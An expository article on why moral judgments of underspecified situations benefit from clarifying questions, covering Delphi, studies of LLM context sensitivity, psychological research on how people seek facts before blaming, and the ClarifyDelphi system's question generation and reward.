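# Clarifying questions before moral verdicts on underspecified social situations

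## Moral verdicts and missing details

Many questions about right and wrong leave out facts needed to answer them. Suppose someone writes, "I read my partner's messages. Was that wrong?" Most people would probably say yes, but the answer depends on consent, the relationship and the setting, none of which the question specifies. If the partner had handed over the phone and asked for help finding an address, reading the messages was harmless. If "partner" means a business partner and the messages were in a shared mailbox, reading them is part of the job. And glancing at a tablet lying open in the kitchen is less serious than unlocking a phone while its owner sleeps.

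A situation is underspecified when its description omits at least one fact that could change the verdict. A clarifying question asks the person for such a fact before or along with the verdict. People often ask each other such questions. Since about 2021, researchers have built software that judges everyday conduct from a sentence or two, and a smaller group has tried to make such software ask clarifying questions first.

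### Default judgments and the facts that change them

The default judgment is the verdict on a description with no further facts added. It is defeasible, which means that further facts can overturn it. The idea of defeasibility comes from logic and applies to beliefs of every kind. *NLI under the Microscope* (2025), a paper on how language models draw inferences, gives an everyday example. Someone told that some people are sitting around a rectangular table may infer that they are in a work meeting, but would drop that inference on learning that the people are toddlers.

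In *Thinking Like a Skeptic*, Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues (2020) turned this into a definition that people can apply to ordinary sentences. A hypothesis that someone draws from a premise is defeasible if some further fact, consistent with the premise, would make a person find the hypothesis less likely to be true. Such a fact is called a weakener, and a fact that makes the hypothesis more likely is called a strengthener. For the default judgment on the messages, "she had asked me to" is a weakener and "she had told me never to touch her phone" is a strengthener.

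For social norms, the researchers dropped the premise and treated the norm itself as the hypothesis. They asked crowdworkers to continue a norm with facts that strengthen it ("especially if...") or weaken it ("unless..."). For example, you should help your family with funeral expenses, especially if they have asked you to chip in, unless you cannot afford it. Other workers rated these facts without being told the intended direction, and correctly identified 85% of the weakeners and 90% of the strengtheners. People therefore largely agree on whether a fact strengthens or weakens a norm.

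RoBERTa, a language model of the time, sorted strengtheners from weakeners for social norms almost as well as people did (86.2% against 87.6%). It relied partly on wording, since it still reached 71.6% when it saw the added fact without the norm. Writing a new strengthener or weakener was much harder, and across the whole dataset the best models succeeded at most 68% of the time. Choosing a clarifying question is closer to writing a new fact than to sorting existing ones, because the questioner has to think of the fact before anyone has mentioned it.

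A weakener doesn't always produce a flip (a change of verdict). The fact that the phone was unlocked counts a little in favour of the person who read it, but probably doesn't change the verdict. Papers also use these terms differently. In *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?*, Rao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) use "strengthen" for any context that makes an act more acceptable. If the default judgment is that setting a fire is dangerous, "at a barbecue" strengthens in their sense but weakens in the sense used by Rudinger and colleagues.

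### What a question can settle

Missing facts are only one reason a verdict may be uncertain. Values can conflict even when every fact is known. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, give the example of lying to protect a loved one's feelings, where "it is wrong to lie" conflicts with "it is wrong to hurt your loved ones". Someone who knows exactly what the lie was and how much the truth would have hurt may still be unsure whether the lie was wrong.

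People and cultures also disagree. A kiss on the cheek is an ordinary greeting in France but rude in Vietnam. Measuring this kind of disagreement requires more judges rather than more facts about the case. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) uses 400 everyday norms that 50 people each labelled, along with the labellers' gender, age and income.

A clarifying question can remove only the uncertainty that comes from missing facts. The asker can supply those facts because they were there, or at least know more than the description contains. More facts about what happened won't settle whether honesty matters more than kindness, or resolve a moral disagreement between two cultures. The asker could say which value matters more to them, but that wouldn't establish whether their priorities are right.

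In practice, the boundary between missing facts and differences of culture or value is not always clear. The answer to "Where did this happen?" is a plain fact, but it determines whose customs apply, so the difference between France and Vietnam no longer matters to the case, although two Parisians may still disagree. Some apparent conflicts of value also disappear with more information. If someone lied to a loved one who would have preferred the truth, there was little kindness in the lie to weigh against honesty. The person asking for a verdict is not always a good source for these details. Someone who read a partner's messages may not know whether the partner would have minded, and has a reason to say the partner wouldn't have.

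### Five ways to reply

Faced with "I read my partner's messages. Was that wrong?", a person or a system can reply in five ways:

- A committed verdict gives a single definite judgment: "Yes, you were wrong to read them."
- A conditional verdict gives a definite judgment for each possible value of the missing fact: "Fine if she had agreed to it, wrong if she had not."
- A hedge signals uncertainty without saying which fact would settle the matter: "It's complicated, and every relationship is different."
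- An abstention gives no verdict: "I'd rather not judge this."
- A clarifying question asks for the fact: "Did she know you were reading them?"

A conditional verdict serves much of the same purpose as a clarifying question without making anyone wait for an answer, but it gets long as the number of missing facts grows. One yes-or-no fact gives two cases, three give eight, and few askers want to read eight verdicts. A hedge is short but doesn't identify any detail the asker could supply. These replies can also be combined. ClarifyDelphi, a system that Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022) trained to ask questions about social situations, gives its default judgment along with a question. Users of the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole" can vote INFO when a post has too little information.

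### Delphi and judgment in isolation

The best-known system that could give only committed verdicts was Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. Visitors typed in a line and got back a few words. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reports that the public sent more than four million queries. Delphi answered "it's wrong" to "killing a bear", "it's okay" to "killing a bear to save a child", and "it's wrong" to "killing a bear to please a child". It could therefore use context that the visitor included but could not ask for details that were missing.

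The training data help to explain why. Delphi learned from 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments, about 1.5 million of which came from *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020). Its 104,000 one-sentence situations include some 62,000 titles of posts on two Reddit forums and 12,000 titles from the advice column Dear Abby, and the rest are sentences from short stories. Crowdworkers saw only the title, not the post in which the writer would normally explain what happened. They wrote 292,000 rules of thumb, such as "It is unacceptable to injure a person", pitched at a five-year-old's level and general enough to fit many situations. Forbes and colleagues noticed that a situation like "punching someone" immediately makes readers wonder why the narrator did it and whether it was justified, but the dataset had no field for those questions.

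On examples held back from training, Delphi's verdicts matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time. The general language model GPT-3 reached 60.2%, or 82.8% with worked examples in its prompt. Because the model and the labellers saw only a short text, these figures don't measure whether a verdict was right for a particular person whose circumstances the text left out. The developers tested added context separately, on 259 situations they wrote for the purpose. When a detail changed people's judgment, Delphi's judgment moved in the same direction every time, and by a matching amount in 74.5% of cases.

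The public quickly found flaws. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts circulated soon after the launch, and that the website had a disclaimer within days.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, objected to the task itself. They argued that Delphi receives situations with little context, often with no subject or with a "you" that could be anyone, as in "stealing money if you are bored". As evidence that real context can change people's moral choices, they cited an experiment in which participants resolved dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper. They added that it is unclear, and perhaps impossible to determine beforehand, which context a given moral decision requires.

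That last point also applies to clarifying questions, since someone has to decide what to ask about, but it has less force there. Whoever asks the question needs only a good guess about what matters in the case at hand, not a complete list of relevant circumstances for all situations, and the person seeking the verdict can add what the question missed. The paper's other objections are harder to answer with clarifying questions. Talat and colleagues hold that a program that outputs moral judgments prescribes norms whatever its makers intend, that an average of opinions is no substitute for debate, and that nobody is accountable for the result. All three objections would also apply to a better-informed Delphi.

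Members of the Delphi team have since worked directly on the problem of missing context. This work produced ClarifyDelphi and a 2023 dataset by Rao and colleagues, which lists contexts that make 115,000 everyday actions better or worse, along with the reasons. For example, knowing where someone lives is neutral in itself, commendable if the purpose is to bring help, and objectionable if the purpose is to spy.

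The 2025 paper by Jiang and colleagues describes two revised versions of Delphi. For Delphi+, they retrained the model on some 78,000 queries from the public website, with verdicts that crowdworkers had checked and corrected. This cut the share of cases in which the model denied some group a basic human right from 1.3% to 0.7%. The other version splits an event into parts, applies rules such as "do not kill" alongside Delphi's own verdicts, and looks for the most consistent overall judgment. Both versions handle the user's text better, but neither obtains more text from the user. The authors now write that Delphi "certainly is not ready" to be an authoritative guide for people's daily decisions.

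### How far added context moves a verdict

People now ask general-purpose chatbots such questions. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, measured how much one added detail changes these models' answers. They began with 302 dilemmas, each with one option that breaks a moral rule and one that keeps it. In one, a gang holds hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The researchers then used GPT-4o to help rewrite the dilemmas in up to three ways: spelling out the good consequences of breaking the rule (269 dilemmas), describing the victims' suffering vividly (138), or replacing the strangers with someone close, such as "your family" (178).

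Each of 22 models had to choose between the two actions 60 times per version, with varied wording and order. The measure is the change between versions in how often the model breaks the rule. If a model chooses to kill the leader in 18 of 60 runs when the hostages are strangers and in 24 of 60 when they are family, the shift is 10 percentage points. This is not a flip, because the model still refuses in most runs.

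Nearly all models shifted towards breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 points. The size of the shift depended little on how strictly a model kept to the rules in the original dilemmas. The researchers also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, and each person saw only one version of each dilemma.

| What the rewrite changes | 15 open models | 7 closed models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | 11.1 | 9.1 | 8.3 |
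| Emotional description | 5.8 | 7.7 | 10.5 |
| Relationship | 4.8 | 6.3 | 12.2 |

*Average shift towards breaking the rule, in percentage points, from Sauter and Schirmer. The model figures cover the 108 dilemmas that have all three rewrites.*

People show the reverse order, with the change of relationship moving them most and models least. The human figures come from a small and mostly young European sample told to follow their gut feeling, which may have favoured emotion and loyalty over calculation. The contrast still matters for anyone who wants a model to ask about missing facts. Of the three rewrites, only the change of relationship clearly supplies a fact that the original lacked. The other two mostly make explicit, or dramatise, what a reader could already work out. Models that respond most to spelled-out consequences may therefore be reacting in part to emphasis. How large that part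 is remains unknown, because the study did not test how far a morally irrelevant addition would move the same models. All the rewrites also favour breaking the rule, so the study provides no evidence about the effect of facts that favour keeping it.

Models and people also differed in which dilemmas a detail changed their verdicts. GPT-5.1's shifts barely correlated with people's (0.06 for consequences, 0.11 for emotion and 0.03 for relationship). A model that chose its questions by what would change its own verdict could easily ask about things that matter little to people.

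The models date from November 2025 or earlier, and the main tests ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Switching it on changed GPT-5.1's average shifts by less than two points but reduced the effect of consequences on the smaller Qwen3-8B from 17.5 points to 11.6. Sauter and Schirmer name the two-option format as a limitation, since a model could not ask who the hostages were.

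## What people ask before they blame someone

People who hear about someone's misconduct can ask for the details that a forced choice leaves out, and psychologists have studied which details they want. Most of this work concerns blame, which is a judgment about a person, rather than wrongness, which is a judgment about an act. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, argue that blame needs grounds in a way that wrongness doesn't. Someone can say "it's just wrong, I can't tell you why", but it would be odd to say that a man deserves blame and offer no reason. The paper's path model describes which facts people therefore need before they blame someone, and the order in which they consider them.

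### The path model of blame

The model has these steps:

1. People notice that something has happened that violates a norm.
2. They decide whether a person or group caused it. If nobody did, they may be angry or sad, but they have nobody to blame.
3. They decide whether that person acted intentionally.
4. If the act was intentional, they consider the person's reasons. If it was unintentional, they consider whether the person should have prevented it (obligation) and whether the person could have (capacity).

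Suppose Monica has a broken arm. We first need to find out how it happened. If Eric broke it, we then need to know whether he meant to. If he did, how much blame he deserves depends on his reasons. He deserves little if he was stopping her from stabbing someone, and a lot if he did it because she had refused to lend him money.

If Eric didn't mean to break her arm, his reasons are no longer relevant. Perhaps he was holding a ladder for her and it slipped. Holding the ladder gave him an obligation to keep it steady, which a passer-by would not have had. He also had the capacity to keep it steady if it slipped because he let go to check his phone, but not if it slipped because the pavement collapsed. Malle and colleagues expect people to consider obligation before capacity because obligation usually takes less information to determine. Knowing someone's role is often enough, whereas capacity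 depends on the person's knowledge, skills and alternatives.

People rarely go through every step, because a description often answers several at once. From "He forgot his wife's birthday," a listener can infer that the lapse was unintentional and that he, as her husband, had an obligation to remember. People also fill in steps from what they already believe, such as that a rival group always means harm. At each remaining step, according to Malle and colleagues, they gather information until they are sure enough of the answer to move on.

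### The order in which people look for facts

*Information-Acquisition Processes in Moral Judgments of Blame* (Guglielmo and Malle, 2017) tested this order in three studies. Participants read short accounts of norm violations and could get more information to work out who or what was to blame. In the first study, the researchers offered particular kinds of information, such as whether the act was intentional, and recorded which offers participants accepted and how quickly. In the second, participants could ask whatever they liked, and the researchers sorted the questions by topic. In the third, participants had only two seconds to accept or refuse each offer.

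The order held in all three. Participants who knew only that something bad had happened mostly wanted to know the cause. Those who knew that a person had caused it wanted to know whether it was intentional, and those who knew it was intentional wanted to know why. Because the order also held under the two-second limit, it probably doesn't depend on careful deliberation.

Unintentional events fitted the model less well: participants often asked whether the person could have prevented the event, but they also asked for background details and whether anyone else had been involved. The study in which participants asked their own questions is the better guide to what a clarifying question should be about, because the information offered to participants was limited to the kinds already in the model. The task may also have favoured the predicted order, since someone trying to find out "who or what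 is to blame" has an obvious reason to start with the cause, while someone deciding whether an act was wrong might start elsewhere.

Monroe and Malle studied how people revise a first verdict when they learn a new fact. In their experiments, which Malle and colleagues summarise, participants read sentences such as "Eric broke Monica's arm", which most people take to describe an accident, and judged how much blame he deserved. They then learned either whether he could have prevented it or what his reason was. A reason implies that he did it on purpose, so on the path model people have to return to the question of intention and follow the other branch. Participants did take longer to revise their judgment after learning a reason. The delay persisted in a follow-up in which most of the stories switched branches, so surprise doesn't explain it.

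These results suggest that people revise blame in an orderly way. The results also give a practical reason to ask about intention early, since knowing whether Eric could have held the ladder steady is of little use if he pushed it. But response times don't show whether people revise their verdicts by the right amount.

### Blaming first and finding reasons afterwards

Other psychologists think the process often runs the other way, with people's reaction to a bad outcome or a bad person shaping what they believe about cause and intention. Guglielmo (2015), in *Moral judgment as information processing*, calls these accounts biased information models. In an earlier chapter, *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe call them "blame-early" models, as opposed to "blame-late" models such as their own. The best-known blame-early theory is Mark Alicke's.

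The standard example is a driver who speeds home in the rain and has an accident that hurts other people. In one version he is rushing to hide cocaine from his parents, and in the other, an anniversary present for them. In the Religion Dispatches interview *You’re Worse When You’re Hiding The Cocaine*, a moral psychologist explains that people give very different answers in the two versions when asked how much control the driver had over the accident, even though the speed and the weather are the same. On the path model, control should affect blame, but here dislike of the driver seems to affect judgments of control.

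The two views also make different predictions about questions. As Guglielmo reads Alicke's theory, people who hear of a sufficiently bad event might blame someone at once and rarely ask about that person's state of mind, unless they have to justify the blame. Guglielmo and Malle's participants did ask about state of mind, which counts against the simplest version of the theory. But they had been told to work out who was to blame and may have expected to defend their answer.

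The theories are also partly compatible, because someone can ask about cause, intention and reasons in the expected order and still interpret each answer in light of an early dislike. The evidence that people seek facts in this order is therefore stronger than the evidence that they use those facts fairly. An early verdict can also affect the wording of a question. "Why were you snooping on her?" implies that the reading was improper, while "How did you come to read them?" does not.

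### Unsure judges and divided judges

A group of judges may still reach different verdicts after asking well-chosen questions. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) distinguish two causes of uncertainty in group judgments. Ambiguity means that an individual judge is unsure about an item, while disagreement means that judges differ, though they may each be quite sure. This roughly matches the earlier distinction between missing facts and differences of value or culture. Chen and Zhang address ambiguity by adding context, and disagreement by having people discuss the item and write a guideline for similar cases.

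Researchers separate ambiguity from disagreement by asking each judge to mark a range of acceptable ratings instead of a single point. They measure ambiguity as the average width of the ranges, and disagreement by how much the ranges overlap. Since wide ranges overlap easily by chance, the disagreement measure subtracts the overlap expected from random placement, then reverses the sign so that higher numbers mean more disagreement.

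Suppose two people each give a range for how toxic a comment is, on a scale from 0 to 1. If one marks 0.1 to 0.2 and the other 0.8 to 0.9, disagreement is 0.1, which is worse than chance. Ambiguity is also only 0.1 because both people are fairly sure of their ratings, so more context would be the wrong remedy for their disagreement. If both mark 0.1 to 0.2, ambiguity stays at 0.1 but disagreement falls to −0.9.

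Chen and Zhang tried both remedies on 50 pairs of words, which crowdworkers rated for similarity, and 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, which they rated for toxicity. Each remedy helped with the items that needed it most:

| Remedy | Items | Measure | Word pairs | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Most ambiguous 10% | Ambiguity | −21.4% | −25.7% |
| Guidelines from discussion | 10% with most disagreement | Disagreement | −22.2% | −11.2% |
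| Context | All items | Disagreement | +2.06% | +3.54% |

*Change in each measure after the remedy, from Chen and Zhang.*

The first two rows are based on about five items per task. Items picked for extreme scores tend to score closer to the average when measured again, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. In a simulation that chose a remedy for each item, both kinds of uncertainty fell for the most uncertain items, but the reduction was not statistically significant when items that needed no remedy were included.

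The last row matters most for clarifying questions. Context slightly increased disagreement when it was added to every item, perhaps because judges who understood a case better took firmer positions on it. An asker's answer to a clarifying question could also make each judge more certain of a verdict while increasing disagreement among them. Judges still need the facts before they discuss a case, because earlier research cited by Chen and Zhang found that deliberation can fail when context is missing.

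People also seek out other people's verdicts. Acierno, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity is linked to information seeking in the moral domain*, ran two experiments with 525 and 544 participants. Each participant read about three real actions by prominent people, chosen because each had one good and one bad result. For example, the singer Akon's lighting project started renewable energy schemes in Africa but supported authoritarian regimes. Participants could then click on up to 100 icons, each revealing one other person's moral judgment of the action, and stop whenever they liked.

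In both experiments, people who said they were more curious clicked on more icons to see opinions about the action, as did people who were less confident. Less confident people also changed their own verdicts more in both experiments, but curiosity didn't predict more change in the first. People looked at fewer opinions when they thought the action was good, although this effect was only borderline in the second experiment. Because the icons showed opinions rather than facts, the experiments don't show that curious people would ask a clarifying question. If the same pattern holds for facts, people may be least likely to ask when their default judgment is favourable, even though a missing fact could overturn that judgment too.

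### Which questions the path model predicts

The path model gives a simple rule for choosing a question: find the first step that the description leaves open, and ask about that.

| Description | What it settles | Next question |
|---|---|---|
| "There's a scratch on my car." | Only the damage | How did it get there? |
| "My neighbour scratched my car." | Who did it | Did she mean to? |
| "My neighbour scratched my car on purpose." | Who did it, and that it was intentional | Why did she do it? |
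| "He forgot his wife's birthday." | Who did it, that it was unintentional, and that he should have remembered | Could he have remembered? |
| "I read my partner's messages." | Who did it, and probably that it was intentional | Why did you read them? |

*The next question for five short descriptions, following the order in the path model.*

People usually describe their own conduct as something they did, often on purpose, so the rule will often lead to asking "why?". Why-questions are common in ClarifyDelphi's training data.

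The rule fits blame better than other verdicts. Guglielmo describes an experiment by the psychologist Fiery Cushman that uses a story about Jenny, who welds metal in a sculpture class. The versions differ in whether she wants to burn her partner, whether she thinks the welding will burn her partner, and whether it does. What Jenny wanted and believed affected judgments of both wrongness and blame. Whether her partner was burned affected blame but made almost no difference to wrongness. So when someone asks "Was that wrong?", it may be more useful to ask what they expected to happen than what did happen. In *Mental states*, a review of this research, Kupfer et al. (2026) conclude that the weight people give to intentions and beliefs varies with the type of judgment and the situation, so no single order of questions is likely to suit every verdict.

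The model is less useful for questions about consent. It starts from an event that people already see as violating a norm, but consent often determines whether a norm was violated. Asking "Why did you read them?" might reveal that the partner had agreed, but someone could answer "I was curious" without mentioning consent.

The model also has no separate step for setting or relationship. Malle and colleagues mention role, relationship and context as sources of an obligation to prevent accidents, and they note that a person's role affects which reasons count as a justification. But the model's sequence of steps wouldn't lead a questioner to ask what kind of partner this was or where the messages were kept. In a case like this, a useful question to ask before the model's first step is whether reading the messages broke any rule between these two people.

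## ClarifyDelphi, a system trained to ask before judging

ClarifyDelphi learned what to ask, first from questions that people wrote and then from a score that rewarded some questions over others, whereas the path model works down a fixed list of facts. Pyatkin and colleagues, who presented the system at a computational linguistics conference in 2023, consider a question most informative when its possible answers lead to different verdicts. If someone says they lied to a friend, "Why did you lie?" is a good question, because the lie may have saved the friend's life or cheated him out of money. "What day was it?" is a poor one, because no likely answer would change the verdict.

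Earlier programs asked clarifying questions about things like images and product descriptions, and most of these questions had a single true answer. ClarifyDelphi's training rewards a question only for how much the verdict would differ between its possible answers, regardless of which answer is true.

### The questions people wrote

The researchers collected about 32,000 questions by showing crowdworkers 6,425 short situations, many of them from Social Chemistry 101, and having five different people write a question about each. The 145 workers had to imagine that a friend or colleague had come to them for advice or a judgment. Above all, they were supposed to ask something whose answer might change their verdict. For "I married my sister's friend", a good question was what the sister thought about it.

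The instructions also ruled out judgmental questions. For "sleeping with someone's partner", workers could ask whether the person was in an open relationship, but not "Is that a moral thing to do?". They were told to avoid yes-or-no questions where possible, which probably made the answers richer but may have steered workers away from consent, since the natural way to ask about it is "Did she agree?". For some situations, such as trying to poison your child, no answer is likely to change anyone's mind. Workers still had to write the best question they could, and ticked a box to indicate that it had been hard.

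Two people rarely asked the same question about a situation. A short description can leave out several relevant facts, and people differ over which they want first. This makes it hard to grade a system against a single reference question, so the researchers' automatic evaluation compared each of ClarifyDelphi's questions with the closest of the five human ones.

A second, machine-made dataset has about 80,000 entries. It builds on the strengtheners and weakeners for social norms that Rudinger and colleagues had collected. The researchers had GPT-3 write a question that each of these facts could answer. For instance, given the norm that you should help with family funeral expenses and the weakener "unless you cannot afford it", a suitable question would be "Can you afford it?". Each entry contains a situation, a default judgment, a question, and an answer marked as a strengthener or weakener.

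### From a question to a score

The researchers trained a question generator on the human-written questions and an answer generator mostly on the machine-made entries. Both are versions of T5-large, a language model with 770 million parameters, tiny by current standards. The steps below show how the system scores a question during training, using a situation from the researchers' instructions to their evaluators and illustrative answers.

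1. The question generator reads "I took the car from my neighbour" and writes "Did you ask your neighbour beforehand?"
2. Delphi gives its default judgment on the situation alone, for example "it's wrong".
3. The answer generator reads the situation, the default judgment and the question, and invents one weakener ("Yes, and he gave me the keys") and one strengthener ("No, he was asleep").
4. Another model fuses each answer with the situation into a single description, such as "taking my neighbour's car after he gave me the keys".
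5. Delphi assigns each of the two descriptions a probability of being bad, okay or good.
6. The score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities.

The answer generator needs the default judgment because the same fact can weaken one verdict and strengthen another. It gave the same answer for both weakening and strengthening on only about 0.05% of questions. Another model checks each answer against the situation and blanks it out if it contradicts the description or repeats what the description implies. Without that check, an answer such as "It was my own car" could earn a high score by changing the situation instead of adding detail to it.

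The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how different two probability distributions are. For distributions P and Q, it compares each with their average, M = (P + Q) / 2:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(x) log₂[P(x) / M(x)] + ½ Σ Q(x) log₂[Q(x) / M(x)]

Here x runs over the three verdicts, and a verdict with probability zero adds nothing to its sum. The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no verdict in common. Suppose Delphi gave the following probabilities for the neighbour's car, after a useful question and a useless one:

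| Question | Answer | Bad | Okay | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did you ask your neighbour beforehand? | Yes, and he gave me the keys | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Did you ask your neighbour beforehand? | No, he was asleep | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| What colour is the car? | Blue | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| What colour is the car? | Red | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

*Illustrative probabilities, not output from Delphi.*

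For the useful question, the average M is 0.50 bad, 0.40 okay and 0.10 good. The sum for "yes" is 0.10 × log₂(0.10/0.50) + 0.70 × log₂(0.70/0.40) + 0.20 × log₂(0.20/0.10) = 0.533. The sum for "no" is 0.90 × log₂(0.90/0.50) + 0.10 × log₂(0.10/0.40) = 0.563. The divergence is the average of the two sums, 0.55. The same calculation for the question about the colour of the car gives 0.002.

The formula gives each answer a weight of one half, as if both were equally likely. A question can therefore score highly because of an answer that almost nobody would give. Calculations of the value of information, by contrast, weight each answer by its probability.

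The formula also treats "bad", "okay" and "good" as unrelated labels. If one answer to a question makes an act certainly okay and the other makes it certainly good, the divergence is 1, the same as if the verdicts were bad and good. But a question that separates bad from good is more useful to someone who wants to know whether they did wrong.

### Learning from the score

Pyatkin and colleagues then used the score to improve the question generator by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a high reward. In each round, the generator wrote one question for each of 64 situations, the other models scored the questions, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation adjusted the generator slightly. Training lasted 6,000 rounds, or about 384,000 questions, and took about two days on four graphics processors.

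The reward was the divergence, rescaled so that an average question from the untrained generator scored about zero. Asking whether the neighbour had agreed would score 1.8, and asking about the colour of the car would score −0.45. Training also penalised the generator for moving away from its original way of writing questions. Reinforcement learning often leads to odd ways of raising a score, and without the penalty, the generator might have drifted towards strings of words that change Delphi's probabilities but that no person would ask.

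Starting from questions written by people made the generator's questions more informative. A generator trained instead on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset in which the accompanying passage answers every question, produced the least informative questions because it had learned to ask about things the text already contained. With human clarifying questions, performance rose until the generator had been trained on about three quarters of the data, or roughly 5,000 situations, and barely improved after that. However, the measure of informativeness was crude. It counted how often a question-answering model failed to find the answer in the situation, and it agreed only moderately with people's ratings (a correlation of 0.31).

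In a side result, the system produced strengtheners and weakeners by writing a question and then answering it. These resembled human-written ones more closely than those earlier models wrote directly. The system scored 34.7 on ROUGE, a measure of shared wording, compared with 18.8 for the best earlier model. Facts that would change a judgment may be easier to think of once someone has decided what to ask about.

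### What people made of the questions

The main test used 500 situations. Crowdworkers first rated each system's questions for grammar, relevance and whether they could bring out new information. Nearly every question was grammatical, and even the weakest system had 448 of its 500 questions advance to the next round. In that round, workers judged whether each situation was generally okay. They then said whether they could think of an answer to the question that would change their mind, and whether they could think of one that would make them more certain.

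ClarifyDelphi was compared with five other methods. One always asked why. Another was the question generator before reinforcement learning, and a third used a trained classifier to select a question. The last two ran candidate questions through the scoring steps and kept the one with the highest divergence, but only one of them checked for answers that contradict or repeat the situation.

| System | Both answers imaginable | Flipping answer imaginable | Supporting answer imaginable | Flips in Delphi's verdict | Average divergence |
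|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClarifyDelphi | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 25% | 0.191 |
| Always ask why | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 22% | 0.159 |
| Filter with answer check | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 33% | 0.259 |
| No reinforcement learning | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 21% | 0.144 |
| Classifier | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 21% | 0.138 |
| Filter without answer check | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.53 | – | – |

*Human ratings (first three columns of figures) and effects on Delphi (last two), from Pyatkin and colleagues.*

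Reinforcement learning raised the share of questions with both kinds of answer from 0.34 to 0.44, so the reward taught the generator something that people recognise. The trained generator's lead over always asking why is smaller, at seven points. If each score is a simple share of about 500 questions, that lead is a little over twice its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), so it is probably real but could be much smaller or larger.

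The simple rule of asking "why?" came second, which fits research on blame in which people who know that an act was intentional go on to ask for the reason. The rule is also a hard baseline for any more elaborate system, because it needs no answer generator and no reward.

It is difficult to ask a question whose answer could flip the verdict. Workers could imagine such an answer for 47% of ClarifyDelphi's questions, and in nearly all of those cases they could also imagine one that supported the verdict. Some of the failures among the other 53% are due to the situation rather than the system, since no answer would excuse poisoning a child. The comparison did not include questions written by people, so it is hard to say how close ClarifyDelphi's 0.44 comes to what a thoughtful person would achieve on the same 500 situations.

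Many of ClarifyDelphi's questions ask for specifics about something vague. "Exterminating pests on your property" prompts "What kind of pests?", and 60% of situations containing the word "something" prompt a question beginning with "what". Its questions also often ask for missing information, such as "What are you anxious about?" in response to "being anxious sometimes". When it asks why, it usually asks about the motives of the person who acted, and only rarely about the other person's view. This is a weakness in cases like the partner's messages, where the verdict may depend on that view.

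Some questions rest on a misreading of the situation. For "agreeing to go out with someone who bullied you", the system asks "Why are they bullying you?", and for paying more than others "because you make more", it asks "What are you making?".

### Why more flips did not mean better questions

The filter with the answer check scores best when measured by Delphi's own judgments. Its questions flipped Delphi's verdict 33% of the time, against 25% for ClarifyDelphi, and produced a higher average divergence. If those percentages count both answers to every question, the practical maximum is near 50%, because a strengthener isn't supposed to flip the verdict. Yet people could imagine both kinds of answer for only 35% of the filter's questions. Pyatkin and colleagues take this as a sign that Delphi's probabilities are not well calibrated and that relying on them too heavily can spread its errors.

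Much of the gap probably arises because the filter always keeps the question with the highest divergence score, so it tends to select questions whose scores are too high. Suppose two candidate questions about the neighbour's car are "Did you ask him?" and "Where were you going?". The first shifts Delphi's probabilities by a sensible amount, giving a divergence of 0.5. For the second, the answer generator happens to produce "to a casino", which shifts the probabilities too far and gives a divergence of 0.6. The filter therefore keeps the second question, although it is the worse one.

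ClarifyDelphi is less exposed to this. One exaggerated score among hundreds of thousands hardly changes what the generator learns, and the finished generator writes its question without using Delphi's scores. This protects only against random errors. If Delphi made the same mistake about many situations, the generator would learn to ask questions that exploit it.

### Three questions at most

Once ClarifyDelphi is trained, a real user answers its questions, so it no longer needs invented answers. The user enters a situation, the system asks a question, and the fusion model works the user's reply into the description. Delphi then gives a new verdict on the longer description, and the system can ask another question about it.

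The researchers stop after three turns. By then the fused sentences start to deteriorate, and the questions become less relevant and more repetitive. They also found that the first two questions generally capture the missing context that matters most. Sample exchanges in the paper suggest that even the second question can add little:

| Situation | First question asks | Reply | Second question asks |
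|---|---|---|---|
| Someone sometimes daydreams | what the daydreams are about | a vacation | what kind of vacation it will be |
| Someone steals from their parents | how they did it | they took the money out of a wallet | how much they took |
| Someone has doubts just before their wedding | the reason for the doubts | the couple met only a month ago | the person's relationship status |

*Two-turn exchanges, paraphrased from Pyatkin and colleagues.*

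Asking what kind of vacation someone is daydreaming about is unlikely to reveal anything wrong with the daydream, and asking about the relationship status of someone about to marry is redundant. The questions about the stolen money are reasonable, since the amount affects how serious a theft is, but neither is about why the person took it, so they wouldn't prompt a child to explain that they needed the money to escape violence at home.

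The exchange ends only when it reaches the technical limit of three. The system doesn't estimate whether another question is worth the user's time, and it asks about a situation whether or not clarification is needed.

### What the ratings leave open

A question can pass the human test without making any verdict more accurate. Workers had to imagine an answer that would change their mind, and no real person was there to give the true one. A worker considering a question about the neighbour's car can easily imagine that the neighbour had said yes. The ratings did not depend on whether he had, or on how often people who describe taking a car turn out to have had permission. The evaluation form did not require workers to write down the answer they imagined, so there is no record of how plausible it was.

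The study also didn't compare a correct verdict based on the full story with the verdicts given before and after a real exchange, and Pyatkin and colleagues don't claim it did. They claim that ClarifyDelphi's questions are more relevant, informative and open to opposing answers than those of competing systems, and the ratings support this. They intend the system for research only, not as a source of advice.

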